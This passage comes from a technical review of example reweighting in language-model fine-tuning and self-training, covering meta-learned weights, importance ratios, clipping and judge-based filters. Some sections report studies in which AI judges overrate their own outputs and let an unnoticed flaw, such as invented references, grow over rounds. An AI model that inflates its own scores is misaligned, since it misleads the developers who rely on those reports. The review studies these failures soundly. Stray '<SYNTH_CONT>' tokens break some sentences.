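where the sum runs over the examples in the current batch. The method computes new weights for every batch and then makes the real update with them, which takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the trusted gradient is (2, 1). Example A has gradient (1, 1) and example B has gradient (1, −3), so their dot products with the trusted gradient are 3 and −1. At a learning rate of 0.1, a step on A alone would lower the trusted loss by about 0.3, and a step on B alone would raise it by about 0.1. A gets a weight of 1 and B gets 0. If B's gradient were (2, 2), its dot product would be 6 and the weights would be 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. B would then have twice A's weight and a gradient twice as long, so it would have four times as much influence on the update, although both gradients point in the same direction.

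Ren and colleagues tested the method on image classification. With 40% of the labels in the CIFAR-10 dataset changed at random and 1,000 correctly labelled images as the trusted set, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 86.9%. But accuracy also reached 86.1% with weights drawn at random and no trusted images. They suggest that random weights act as a strong regulariser, which would make wrong labels harder to memorise.

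The trusted set mattered more when the errors had a pattern. When 40% of the labels were wrong and all the wrong ones gave the same class, random weights reached 69.5% accuracy and learned weights reached 86.7%, with ten trusted images per class. Ordinary training, stopped early and followed by fine-tuning on the trusted images, is simpler and did nearly as well, at 85.2%. The gap was larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, where learned weights reached 59.3% and fine-tuning reached 55.2%.

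A weight chosen for its effect on the next step can be a poor choice for the rest of training. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this problem for learning rates. In its simplified model, the loss is steep in some directions and shallow in others, and the gradients are noisy. A small learning rate quickly damps the random movement in the steep directions, which lowers the loss at once, but the model then makes little progress in the shallow ones. Even optimising over 100 steps gave learning rates that were too small by orders of magnitude. Ren and colleagues' normalisation stops the weights from shrinking the whole step in this way, but weights chosen for their effect on a single step could still favour examples that help immediately over examples whose benefit builds up slowly.

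The one-step signal also fades as the model fits the trusted set, because g_v shrinks towards zero and so does every product with it. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, analyse a version that adjusts each weight gradually between 0 and 1. For very wide networks and two well-separated classes, they prove that the weights of mislabelled examples fall to zero and stay there until the trusted loss is small. The guarantee ends at that point, and in an experiment on handwritten digits the weights drifted slightly upwards late in training. Ren and colleagues' normalisation could make this problem worse, because it can turn tiny products into large weights. If a sound example has a product of 0.001 and estimation error gives a mislabelled one 0.002, their weights become 1/3 and 2/3.

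### Differentiating through longer stretches of training

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, look much further ahead. They train reward models, which score responses to a prompt, on preference pairs. The loss is the logistic loss of DPO, with the difference between two scores as the margin. For each pair, they compute a *metagradient*, the rate at which the trusted loss after a stretch of training would change if that pair had counted slightly more. The procedure is as follows:

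1. Every weight starts at one, and a full pass over the data is usually divided into ten segments.
2. The model trains through one segment with the current weights.
3. The method differentiates the trusted loss back through all the updates in that segment and adjusts the weights.
4. After the last segment, the model returns to its starting parameters and the next pass begins with the learned weights. Most experiments use between five and fifteen passes.

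With 30,000 pairs and batches of 128, a pass has 234 steps, so each segment covers about 23 steps. Driss and colleagues found that cutting the segments to around a single step made the results significantly worse. This is direct evidence that looking one step ahead is a poor way to choose example weights. Wu and colleagues' evidence for this was indirect because they studied learning rates.

A separate weight for every pair is useless for pairs that arrive later. A second version of the method therefore predicts the weight from text embeddings, lists of numbers with which a frozen model represents the content of a text. It joins the embeddings of the prompt and the two responses into one list φ of 4,608 numbers and computes

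w = log(1 + exp(a·φ + b))

The method learns a and b, which together contain 4,609 numbers however large the dataset is. This version did about as well as separate weights. But a·φ adds up contributions from the prompt and from each response, so the rule can learn to favour a topic or a style but can't determine whether 54 is the right answer to a particular question.

Driss and colleagues learned the weights on a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters and used them unchanged to train models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. All three did better than with equal weights. A rule learned on a set with about 45,000 human-labelled pairs also helped when they applied it to the full set of about 155,000, most of which they had not used to learn it.

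This could be useful in self-training, where each round produces new responses. However, the unseen pairs came from the same source as the original ones. A model that changes between rounds may produce responses unlike any the rule was trained on.

### How much the learned weights helped

The main training data were 155,577 preferences from users of Arena, a service where people compare two models' responses. In one experiment, the trusted set contained 6,796 pairs on science, mathematics and programming, labelled by qualified annotators or by checks of mathematical correctness. Another 6,796 pairs served as the test set. Learned weights reduced the test loss from 0.6631 to 0.5572.

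A model that always gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned very little that applied to these subjects. Its loss corresponds to a typical probability of 51.5% for the preferred response, compared with 57.3% for the weighted model, which was clearly better but still far from certain. The loss doesn't give either model's accuracy, because it depends on confidence as well as on the order of the scores.

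In a separate comparison, weighting reached a loss of 0.578, compared with 0.619 for TRAK, the best selection method. TRAK estimates how much each training example contributes to performance on the trusted set and keeps the highest-scoring ones. It worked best when it kept 90% of the data, and its loss rose to 1.023 when it kept 10%. Weighting also led on the three other training sets, by 0.025 to 0.033. The two methods also differ in how they estimate an example's value, so these gaps don't show that graded weights are better than a filter. Testing a filter that used the learned weights as its scores would separate the two explanations.

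The weights in this method don't have to average one, so some of the gain could come from a change in step size. AdamW cancels most of a constant change. The embedding rule can't lower the weights late in a pass, because it has no information about when a pair appears, yet it performed about as well. Step size is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain.

The experiment with synthetic labels is the most relevant to self-training. Driss and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash choose the better response in each Arena pair, and its choices matched the human choices 68% of the time. They trained on 45,000 human-labelled pairs, on 110,000 different pairs labelled by Gemini, and on both sets together. The trusted set held 3,000 human preferences on expert-level prompts.

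With equal weights, the human labels alone gave the lowest test loss. With learned weights, the combination of human and Gemini labels did best. The test set had only 547 pairs, however, so a small difference between the combination and the human labels alone could be due to chance.

Even this experiment did not test self-training. The responses already existed, and none came from the model being trained. Only the labels were synthetic, and a different model produced them. The trained model was also a reward model, which scores responses rather than writing them. Weights may correct errors in a judge's labels more easily than errors in a model's own responses, which can include no good examples.

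Some of the runs overfitted the trusted set. When Driss and colleagues learned weights for all 155,577 pairs from the 3,000 expert-level preferences, the first few adjustments lowered the test loss, but later ones overfitted. They used 100 further examples to decide when to stop.

Trusted examples may also be more useful as training data than for learning the weights. Driss and colleagues split trusted science, mathematics and programming pairs between the two uses. For every total they tested, test loss was lowest when they used 250 pairs to learn the weights and added the rest to the training set.

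Weighting also takes a lot of computation. On 77,000 pairs and the 0.5-billion-parameter model, it needed about 58 GPU-hours before it outperformed every method that used less compute. Liang and colleagues point out that many weighting and selection methods need full gradients, which training doesn't normally assemble in one place when a model is too large for one device.

### Weights for text that a model wrote

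Earlier work applied learned weights to text written by a model, but used the text to train a small classifier rather than the model that wrote it. In *Self-Guided Noise-Free Data Generation for Efficient Zero-Shot Learning*, Gao, Pi and colleagues (2022) had GPT2-XL write texts in a requested category, such as positive film reviews, and used that category as the label. Their method, SunGen, solves the two-level problem without trusted examples by using more synthetic text in the outer level, with a loss that tolerates wrong labels.

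That loss is a constant times 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the label. Suppose there are two categories and 30% of the labels are wrong at random. If p is now the probability of the true category, the average loss is proportional to

0.7 · (1 − p) + 0.3 · p = 0.7 − 0.4p

This average is lowest at p = 1, just as it would be with correct labels, whereas the usual logarithmic loss would be lowest at p = 0.7. If 60% of the labels were wrong, the average would be 0.4 + 0.2p, and a classifier that is always wrong would have the lowest loss. The same can happen within one kind of text. If GPT2-XL mislabels most sarcastic reviews, weights that teach this mistake lower the outer loss, even if nearly all the other labels are right.

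SunGen raised the average accuracy of a small classifier on eight tasks from 74.4% to 81.6%. On four of the tasks, Gao and colleagues also tested a version that used human-labelled examples and the ordinary loss in the outer level. SunGen did better than this version on three tasks and slightly worse on the fourth. This suggests a trusted set is sometimes unnecessary, though the two versions differ in their loss as well as their data.

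High weights didn't always mean correct labels. Gao and colleagues used a stronger classifier to check the 10,000 texts with the highest weights. For Yelp reviews, 85% of these had the right label, compared with 94% of the unweighted data. They argue that highly weighted texts are harder and more informative, but some may just be mislabeled. Low weights were a more reliable sign of wrong labels, since fewer than 5% of the 10,000 film reviews with the lowest weights had the right label.

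Kuo, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal*, avoid the two-level problem by returning to the importance ratio, which is easier to estimate for a category label than for a whole response. They train one classifier on 200 to 400 real examples and another on text written by GPT-3.5. The weight of a synthetic text is the probability the first classifier gives its label, divided by the probability the second gives it. A second version divides instead by the probability from the classifier being trained on the weighted data, so the weights change as that classifier learns. Both versions correct only the relation between text and label, and assume that the synthetic texts themselves resemble real ones.

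The table gives percentage accuracy on financial sentiment, irony in tweets, and whether two sentences mean the same.

| Training | Financial | Irony | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small real set alone | 78.1 | 62.5 | 73.2 |
| Synthetic, equal weights | 77.4 | 76.9 | 72.0 |
| Synthetic, two-level method from 2019 | 71.7 | 71.4 | 67.1 |
| Synthetic, SunGen | 80.5 | 79.0 | 71.7 |
| Synthetic, fixed ratio | 82.1 | 81.9 | 75.8 |
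| Synthetic, changing ratio | 82.7 | 78.4 | 75.8 |

The older two-level method did worse than equal weights on all three tasks, so learned weights don't always help. Weighting by the ratio beat equal weights on all three, even on irony, where the classifier fitted to real examples was right only 62.5% of the time. But the irony results are hard to interpret, because training on the full real dataset reached only 68.8%. The comparison also lacks the natural control, a run that simply adds the real examples to the synthetic ones.

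### What a trusted set can certify

A low loss on held-out trusted examples is evidence that the model will do well on average on similar examples, by the standards of whoever labelled them. A low loss on the examples used to learn the weights is weaker evidence, as the overfitting in Driss and colleagues' experiments shows. Ren and colleagues require the trusted set to be unbiased and consistent with the final evaluation. Zhang and colleagues say that researchers don't yet fully understand how the trusted set's quality and bias affect the result.

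Driss and colleagues prove that as few as four trusted examples can be enough to choose good training data for linear regression. The proof assumes that the best subset of the data can be found exactly, and it reduces the problem to two unknown coefficients, which four examples can check. A language model's behaviour has far more dimensions, so a small trusted set will leave some of them unchecked.

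Suppose the trusted set contains only complete arithmetic questions, like the one about the baker. The synthetic data include an incomplete one: a baker buys 7 boxes of 12 eggs and uses some of them, so how many are left? The right response is that the question doesn't give enough information. The model instead assumed that the baker used 30 eggs and correctly calculated 54.

Suppose one parameter controls skill at arithmetic and another controls how readily the model points out missing information. Training moves them in the direction (1, 0) on the trusted set, (1, 0) on an ordinary correct solution, and (1.5, −2) on the solution with the invented number. The two solutions' dot products with the trusted direction are 1 and 1.5, so the one-step method gives them weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The second parameter then moves by 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, compared with −1 under equal weights. The learned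 weights improve arithmetic slightly faster, but they also make the model more inclined to invent missing facts, which the trusted loss doesn't measure.

Adding a few examples of the missing behaviour may not be enough. If one in ten trusted examples pairs an incomplete question with the right response and has direction (0, 5), the average direction becomes (0.9, 0.5). The weight of the invented solution falls from 0.6 to 0.28 but stays positive, because most of the trusted loss still concerns arithmetic.

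*DRIVE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the same kind of trade-off in a real model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on mathematics. Its method calculates weights from losses and the variety of the data, with no trusted set, and the experiment doesn't test noisy synthetic data. The model trained with the full method scored 77.0% on GSM8K and averaged 57.5% on tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming. Without the part of the weight meant to preserve existing abilities, the GSM8K score rose to 79.8% and the general average fell to 52.2%. A trusted set of grade-school mathematics would have favoured the second version.

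## How weighting can fail or make errors worse

Weights learned from a trusted set can be too low for the kinds of examples missing from that set. When weights come from a judge's scores, the judge may give high scores to the same flaw in every round, and self-training then makes the flaw more common. Weighting can also concentrate influence on so few examples that training becomes noisy. If a large network trains for long enough, the weights may have little effect.

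### A flaw the judge never notices

Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses, and 300 of them are bad. A judge is right about each one 80% of the time, and its mistakes are random. It approves 560 of the 700 good responses and 60 of the 300 bad ones, so the bad share of the training data falls from 30% to 9.7%.

Now suppose 100 of the bad responses contain an invented reference, and the judge never detects this flaw. It approves all 100, along with 40 of the other bad responses and 560 good ones. The share of responses with an invented reference rises from 10% to 14.3%. The table extends this calculation to later models, assuming that each new model reproduces the approved mixture exactly and that the judge doesn't change.

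| Round | Bad share, random mistakes | Bad share, unnoticed flaw | Share with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 9.7% | 20.0% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 19.4% | 18.0% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 22.1% | 21.7% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 30.4% | 30.4% |

With the unnoticed flaw, overall quality improves for two rounds, so a developer who tracked only that measure would see no reason to stop. By round five, the share of bad responses is slightly higher than at the start, and almost all of them have the same flaw.

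The second judge's lower accuracy, 72%, isn't the main problem. A judge with the same accuracy but random errors would still cut the share of bad examples to 14.3% in the first round and 6.1% in the second.

Graded weights don't prevent this. The flaw eventually disappears only if the judge gives flawed responses less weight, on average, than good ones. With weights of exp(r/β) and β = 0.25, if the judge scores flawed responses 0.1 higher than good ones, the ratio of flawed to good responses grows by a factor of about 1.5 every round.

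### Do models favour their own responses?

A model that judges its own responses is likely to overlook its habitual mistakes. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had models translate sentences, score their own translations and revise them, keeping a revision only if the model's own score improved. Scores ran from −25 to 0. A human annotator scored 50 Yoruba-to-English translations before any revision and after ten revisions. Compared with the human scores, GPT-4's were 8.1 points too high before revision and 14.6 after, and Gemini's were 9.6 and 17.6 points too high. The translations had not measurably improved. In one example, "4-month-old mice" became "four rats". After two revisions, GPT-4 had raised its score from −11 to 0, while the human score was still −11.

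Not all newer models favour their own responses. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of responses that two outside models had scored as about equally good. Each judge saw a pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if the judge made it both times. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43% from pairs written by other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Eight models favoured their own responses, nine disfavoured them, and three were close to neutral. More capable models weren't reliably fairer judges.

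Subtracting the baseline can't remove general preferences for a style, although Yang, Hu and colleagues say it does. The baseline counts each outside pair from both sides, so it equals half the rate at which the judge gives a consistent verdict. A judge that likes bulleted lists, and also writes them, would still appear to favour itself. For self-training, it hardly matters whether the judge prefers lists or its own outputs, since either preference would reinforce the lists.

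A stronger objection is that apparent self-preference may reflect judges' unreliability on questions they can't answer. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and measured how often it preferred its own wrong answer to a better one. They then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, but some models still favored their own answers. On the questions it failed in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answer an average probability of 62% of being the better one, compared with about 43% for another model's wrong answer.

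This result removes most of the evidence for favouritism, but most of the danger to self-training remains. If a judge is least reliable on the questions the model gets wrong, its mistakes aren't random, regardless of who wrote the answers.

A judge's favouritism towards a model's writing may do less harm when the model wrote all the candidates. If the judge adds two points to everything the model writes, the bonus cancels when the weights are normalised within each prompt. The bonus does harm when it varies between the model's own responses, for example if it grows as a response becomes more typical of the model's style. A uniform bonus also matters when the candidates include responses from other sources, or when the filter has a fixed pass mark.

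### Selecting too hard on an imperfect score

Xu, Zhu and colleagues also tested the selection step of self-training directly. Three models each wrote up to 32 translations of a sentence and picked the one they scored highest. LLaMA2-7B overrated its chosen translations by 8.75 points with one candidate, 14.1 with four and 20.9 with 32. The other two models also overrated their choices by more with 32 candidates than with one, both by 18.5 points.

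Some of this increase would appear even if the judge's errors were random. The highest of 32 noisy scores is usually high partly by luck, so it overstates the winner's quality. This overestimate isn't harmful in itself, because the winner can still be better than an average candidate. Xu and colleagues report the bias of the selected translations but not their quality, so the experiment doesn't show whether selection made them worse.

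A flaw that always receives the top score is more dangerous, because sampling more candidates makes it more likely to be selected. If each response independently has a 10% chance of containing the flaw, the best-scoring of k responses contains it with probability 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 34% for four candidates, 57% for eight and 97% for 32. Lowering β in the weight exp(r/β) has a similar effect, because it also shifts weight to the highest-scoring responses.

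Judges can overrate some features of a response, such as its length. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, trained Llama-2-7B with DPO on its own responses, using another language model to rank them for helpfulness. The responses kept getting longer during training and became much longer than those of a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The win rate against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-4, also rose. If GPT-4 also prefers longer answers, part of that improvement comes from the same bias.

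Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth in response length and kept the win rate high. A stronger version of the instruction made the responses less helpful. This remedy works only for a bias the developer has already identified.

### How a small bias grows over rounds

Ren, Guo and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such growth. They treat each model as a learner with a prior, which favours some hypotheses over others. Each learner updates on data from its predecessor, picks the most probable hypothesis and generates data for its successor. They prove that if every learner has the same prior, the probability eventually concentrates on one hypothesis, which is a peak of the prior among those the filter allows. A slight initial preference can therefore grow into near certainty.

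In one experiment, language models invented acronyms, with each generation learning from examples in its prompt and no change to its parameters. When between four and ten of the 20 starting acronyms were common words, more than 92% of the final acronyms were common words. When only two were, the final share was 44%. Showing each generation only acronyms that were not common words kept the final share between 22% and 50%.

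The proof doesn't cover a process that keeps adding outside information, such as the approved targets in self-play or the recorded answers that a mathematics checker uses. Both can change the model's initial tendencies, but neither corrects a habit that the targets share or that the checker can't detect.

Growth also isn't always steady. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran ten generations of self-training on LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Each generation started from the original base model, so only the data carried over. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical forms. Without a filter, this score rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping the 70% of the text that a larger model rated highest sustained the score, while keeping a random 70% did not.

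A developer who stopped measuring after three generations would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion, as in the table above. However, the experiment measured structure, not correctness, and didn't include a filter based on the model's own judgement. Its results support selection by a separate judge but don't show the effect of a biased judge.

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, feedback from a separate scoring model that could see the correct translation also helped. The bias was much lower, and quality improved over the revisions. That test was favourable, since much of self-training has no correct response available. LLaMA2-70B's bias levelled off after the fifth revision, while the bias of the smaller models kept growing. But size looks like an unreliable remedy, because in Roytburg and colleagues' controlled tests from 2026, the larger Qwen models often showed more self-preference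 than the smaller ones.

Changing the judge's instructions can help too. Yang and colleagues asked the biased judges to compare responses separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then take a majority vote. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, but more than two thirds of it remained and could still compound.

### How many examples do the work

Even accurate scores can produce poor training if a few examples receive nearly all the weight. The effective sample size measures this:

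n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

If the examples' gradients vary independently and by the same amount, their weighted average is as noisy as a plain average over n_eff examples. Equal weights on all N examples give n_eff = N, and a filter that keeps k of them gives n_eff = k.

In the earlier example of four responses with rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and −1, the weights exp(r/β) at β = 1 are 2.72, 1.65, 1 and 0.37. Their sum is 5.74 and the sum of their squares is 11.2, so n_eff is about 2.9. At β = 0.25, n_eff is 1.3, as given in that example.

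A low effective sample size isn't always bad. If only one of the four responses is correct, a filter that keeps only that one has an effective sample size of 1 and discards nothing worth imitating. Effective sample size also doesn't depend on whether the weights are right. The reduction is less severe across many prompts than the figure for one prompt suggests. If 10,000 prompts each have these four responses, and the weights are normalised within each prompt, the 40,000 responses have an effective sample size of about 13,000 at β = 0.25.

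Importance weights are harder to use for whole responses, because each weight is a product over tokens. If the logarithm of the weight is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the effective sample size n_eff of a large dataset of N responses is about N · exp(−s²). If each of 300 tokens independently contributes a standard deviation of 0.1 to the logarithm, then s² = 3, and 10,000 responses have an effective sample size of about 500. If each token contributes 0.2, then s² = 12 and the formula gives less than one, so the largest weight in the sample dominates the rest.

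Weights based on the model's current probabilities can become more concentrated during training. Zhu, Su and colleagues argue that this happens in DFT, which gives more weight to tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. Training makes those tokens more likely still, which raises their weights again. To counter this, they add a KL-divergence penalty for moving away from the base model.

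LLaMA-2-7B averaged 31.4% accuracy over three medical tests before training. After training on 10,000 medical questions, it scored 33.4% with plain SFT, 29.2% with DFT, and 42.0% with DFT plus the penalty. Adding the penalty to plain SFT lowered its score to 31.0%. For a Qwen model trained on 10,000 mathematics problems, the penalty raised DFT's average only from 27.8% to 28.8%, and with 30,000 problems it lowered the average slightly. On the medical data, DFT's KL divergence from the base model grew large without the penalty and stayed small with it, which is direct evidence of drift. The shrinking sample size is also a plausible explanation of the harm, but these results don't separate its effect from that of drift.

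### What clipping and normalisation cost

Clipping limits the weights. Suppose 99 common examples each have a weight of 0.5 and one rare example has a weight of 50.5, so the average is one. The rare example has 50.5% of the total weight, and n_eff is about 3.9. Capping weights at 5 raises n_eff to about 60 but cuts the rare example's share to 9.2%.

If the weights are correct, responses of the rare kind should make up about half of what the model learns from, but clipping reduces their share to less than a tenth. More data would reduce the noise but not this bias, because the same cap would apply to every new example. The cap also limits the effect of weights that are too large by mistake, so the bias may be worth accepting when the weights are rough estimates.

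Normalisation can introduce its own bias, because dividing by the sum of the sampled weights makes each response's weight depend on which others were sampled. Suppose a model writes a plain and a counting response equally often, with correct weights of 1.8 and 0.2. The plain response should then have 90% of the weight. With only one response per prompt, normalisation turns every weight into one, so the plain response has 50% on average and the weighting has no effect. The table shows the plain response's average share as the number of responses per prompt increases.

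| Responses per prompt | Plain response's average share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 4 | 83% |
| 8 | 88% |
| Unlimited | 90% |

This bias shrinks as the model writes more responses to each prompt, unlike the bias from a fixed cap. Adding prompts doesn't reduce it.

### When weights stop mattering

Suppose each training example has its own adjustable score and two possible answers, one right and one wrong, which each start with a probability of one half. The next table gives the right answer's probability for two examples with weights of 1 and 10. Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

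| Training time | Weight 1 | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |

The model reaches each level of confidence ten times sooner on the example with the larger weight, but it approaches certainty on both. A model with enough capacity to fit every example doesn't have to fit one worse to fit another better, so the weights mostly determine the order in which it learns them.

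Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, observed this in real networks. They trained image classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, there was no clear relation between the two. The same happened when they changed 5% of the labels, because the network could still fit the wrong ones.

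L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the effect, but dropout did not. Removing examples of one class had a lasting influence on the predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo it.

In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) attribute the fading to gradient descent's tendency to favour solutions with large margins. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) extend the analysis to weights that change during training. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training with equal weights.

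The simplest proof is for a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained with a squared-error loss. Each update adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters, and the example weights change only those multiples. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one combination of them fits every example. Any weighting that drives the training error to zero therefore produces the same model.

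The result carries over approximately to extremely wide networks under four main conditions:

- Training continues until the error is close to zero, with no early stopping.
- Every weight settles at a value above zero.
- The learning rate is small enough.
- Any regularisation is too weak to worsen the fit to the training data noticeably.

The second condition excludes filters, which is consistent with Byrd and Lipton's finding that removing examples has a lasting effect. For the logistic loss used in classification, Zhai and colleagues prove the unregularised result only for linear models.

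### Does fine-tuning meet these conditions?

Zhu, Su and colleagues trained for one pass over the dataset for mathematics and three for medicine, and Guo and colleagues used three passes per generation. These numbers are far from the limit that these proofs describe. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an earlier language model, to recognise paraphrases. The models with the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle, while developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that with a limited number of steps, weights can still matter by affecting the margin and by balancing the training data against the target data.

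The gains Driss and colleagues got from learned weights support this, since they stopped both the weighted and unweighted runs early. But early stopping isn't always enough. Zhai and colleagues cite tests on real applications in which methods of this kind brought no significant improvement even with early stopping.

When a dataset contains several different responses to the same prompt, no model can give all of them a probability of one. As in the baker example, their probabilities move towards their shares of the weight, however long training lasts. Weighting these responses by reward can therefore have a permanent effect, unlike weighting examples that the model can fit separately.

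A model can usually widen the margin on all its preference pairs at once, unless some of them conflict. As with CW-PO, a low weight on a mislabelled pair therefore only delays the model from learning the wrong preference. Self-play reuses its targets, which exposes the model to any errors in them more often. Even if each round is short, four rounds of two passes each would show the model every target eight times.

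Self-training gives weights another way to have a lasting effect. If a round stops while the weights still influence the model, they also influence the responses it generates for the next round. Training longer on those new responses won't bring back the ones that the earlier weights made rare.

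## Does reweighting improve alignment?

In most published comparisons, a model trained on reweighted data scores slightly higher than one trained on the same data with equal weights. The few direct comparisons between reweighting and filtering have conflicting results, so it is less clear whether reweighting is also better than filtering. Most of the gains are in mathematics and general knowledge, so they don't show whether the model has become more helpful, honest or safe.

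### What the papers call alignment

Li and colleagues, who developed TPAW, consider a model aligned when its responses match a target dataset. They track this with the implicit reward of the target responses. A model could meet this standard perfectly and still copy every fault in the targets.

Zhou and colleagues, who developed WPO, measure how often a version of GPT-4, acting as judge, prefers the model's responses. In *RLHF in an SFT Way*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) aim for responses that are helpful and harmless, the usual goals of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model to earn high scores from a reward model fitted to human preferences. Other papers report whether a model follows explicit instructions or repeats common falsehoods.

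The table sorts the main tests by what they measure.

| What the test measures | Tests |
|---|---|
| Match to a target dataset | Probability or implicit reward of the targets |
| Preference of a judge | AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench, reward-model scores |
| Following explicit instructions | IFEval |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA |
| Harmlessness | Responses to prompts that try to provoke harmful answers |
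| Knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code | GSM8K, MATH, AIME, ARC, MMLU, BBH, MuSR, GPQA, HumanEval |

Most of the evidence belongs in the last row. Ten of the twelve tests that Li and colleagues ran measure knowledge, common sense or reasoning, and only IFEval and TruthfulQA come closer to measuring conduct. EAST and RIFT have only mathematics scores. These tests can miss bad behaviour. For example, a model that invents a number whenever a question leaves one out loses no points on GSM8K, because its questions are complete.

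TruthfulQA is also an uncertain measure of honesty. In Zhu and colleagues' Proximal SFT experiments, plain SFT on long mathematical solutions raised a Llama model's TruthfulQA score from 55.1 to 67.1 but lowered a Qwen model's from 66.1 to 63.1. Solving equations doesn't teach a model to reject popular myths, so the test must partly measure general reasoning or familiarity with its format.

TPAW's results on this test are no clearer. Its final Qwen model scored 47.9 to SPIN's 48.4, and its final Llama model scored 54.4 to SPIN's 53.9. The standard error for Qwen is about 1.5 points. DPO with preference labels scored higher than both methods, with 49.4 on Qwen and 57.4 on Llama.

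### Weights against equal weights

The next table gives one result from each of nine studies. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Method and study | Model | Source of noise | Basis of the weight | Without → with weights | Reported uncertainty | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPAW, Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Own responses too similar to the targets | Fall in target probability, checkpoint margins | 55.7 → 56.9 | Standard error about 1.4 | School mathematics |
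| EAST, Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Own correct solutions of uneven value | Entropy of the answers | 85.0 → 86.1 | None | School mathematics |
| IWSI-w, Jiang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Own solutions, checked only by a vote | Ratio of losses | 34.0 → 34.2 | None | Mathematics, inference, common sense |
| RIFT, Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Own wrong solutions | Reward | 45.8 → 48.7, against a filter | Over a point between runs, on a smaller model | Mathematics |
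| DFT, *On the Generalization of SFT* | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Unlikely tokens in given solutions | Token probability | 18.0 → 31.6 | None | Mathematics |
| Proximal SFT, Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Given solutions unlike the model's own | Clipped probability ratio | 63.1 → 67.2 | None | TruthfulQA |
| WPO, Zhou and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Other models' responses | Response probability | 20.6 → 24.4 | Standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.4 over five runs | Win rate, judged by GPT-4-turbo |
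| CW-PO, Afzali and colleagues | OPT-1.3B, Qwen2.5-7B | Preference labels from a small model | Confidence in the label | 63.8 → 72.3 | None | Win rate, judged by a reward model |
| VAR, Du and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Responses in a preference dataset | Exponential of the reward | No unweighted score; DPO 68.0, VAR 68.3 | 0.1 and 0.5 over three evaluation seeds | Reward-model score |

Every study with an unweighted or filtered comparison reports a gain. But each row comes from the paper that proposed the method, and some of these weights do much worse when other researchers test them. Ackermann and colleagues found an average difference of 0.1 points between WPO and DPO, and Zhu and colleagues got a lower AIME score with DFT than with plain SFT. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own, so the original papers may overestimate a method's benefit and tests by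 other researchers may underestimate it.

Wang and colleagues also tested WPO's weights independently, using them as a baseline for EAST with three training losses, two models and two mathematics benchmarks. The weights added an average of 0.2 points over the twelve comparisons. This gain is small but unsurprising, since the model being trained had written all the responses, which left WPO little to correct.

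The same experiments also suggest that a gain of half a point may not mean much. Wang and colleagues tried weighting each example by its perplexity, which is high when the model gives the response a low probability. This is roughly the opposite of WPO's rule, which gives more weight to likely responses. With SFT, WPO's weights added 0.4 points on average, and the opposite weights added 0.5. Since nearly opposite rules produced similar gains, the direction of the weights probably isn't the cause. EAST added 1.25 points in the same four comparisons, but part of that gain may come from tuning its exponents on the test questions, as may also be true of TPAW's settings.

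DFT has by far the largest gain in the table, nearly 14 points, but its evaluation may favour it. The scores average sixteen attempts per question, sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's token probabilities unaltered. DFT gives the most weight to tokens that are already likely, which should leave less probability for stray ones. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens, and each has a 0.2% chance of being a stray token that ruins it. The solution then has a 67% chance of avoiding such an error. Halving the chance of a stray token raises this to 82%, even if the model's mathematics hasn't improved. A developer could get much of that benefit by lowering the temperature, so a comparison at low temperature would show how much of the gain comes from better reasoning.

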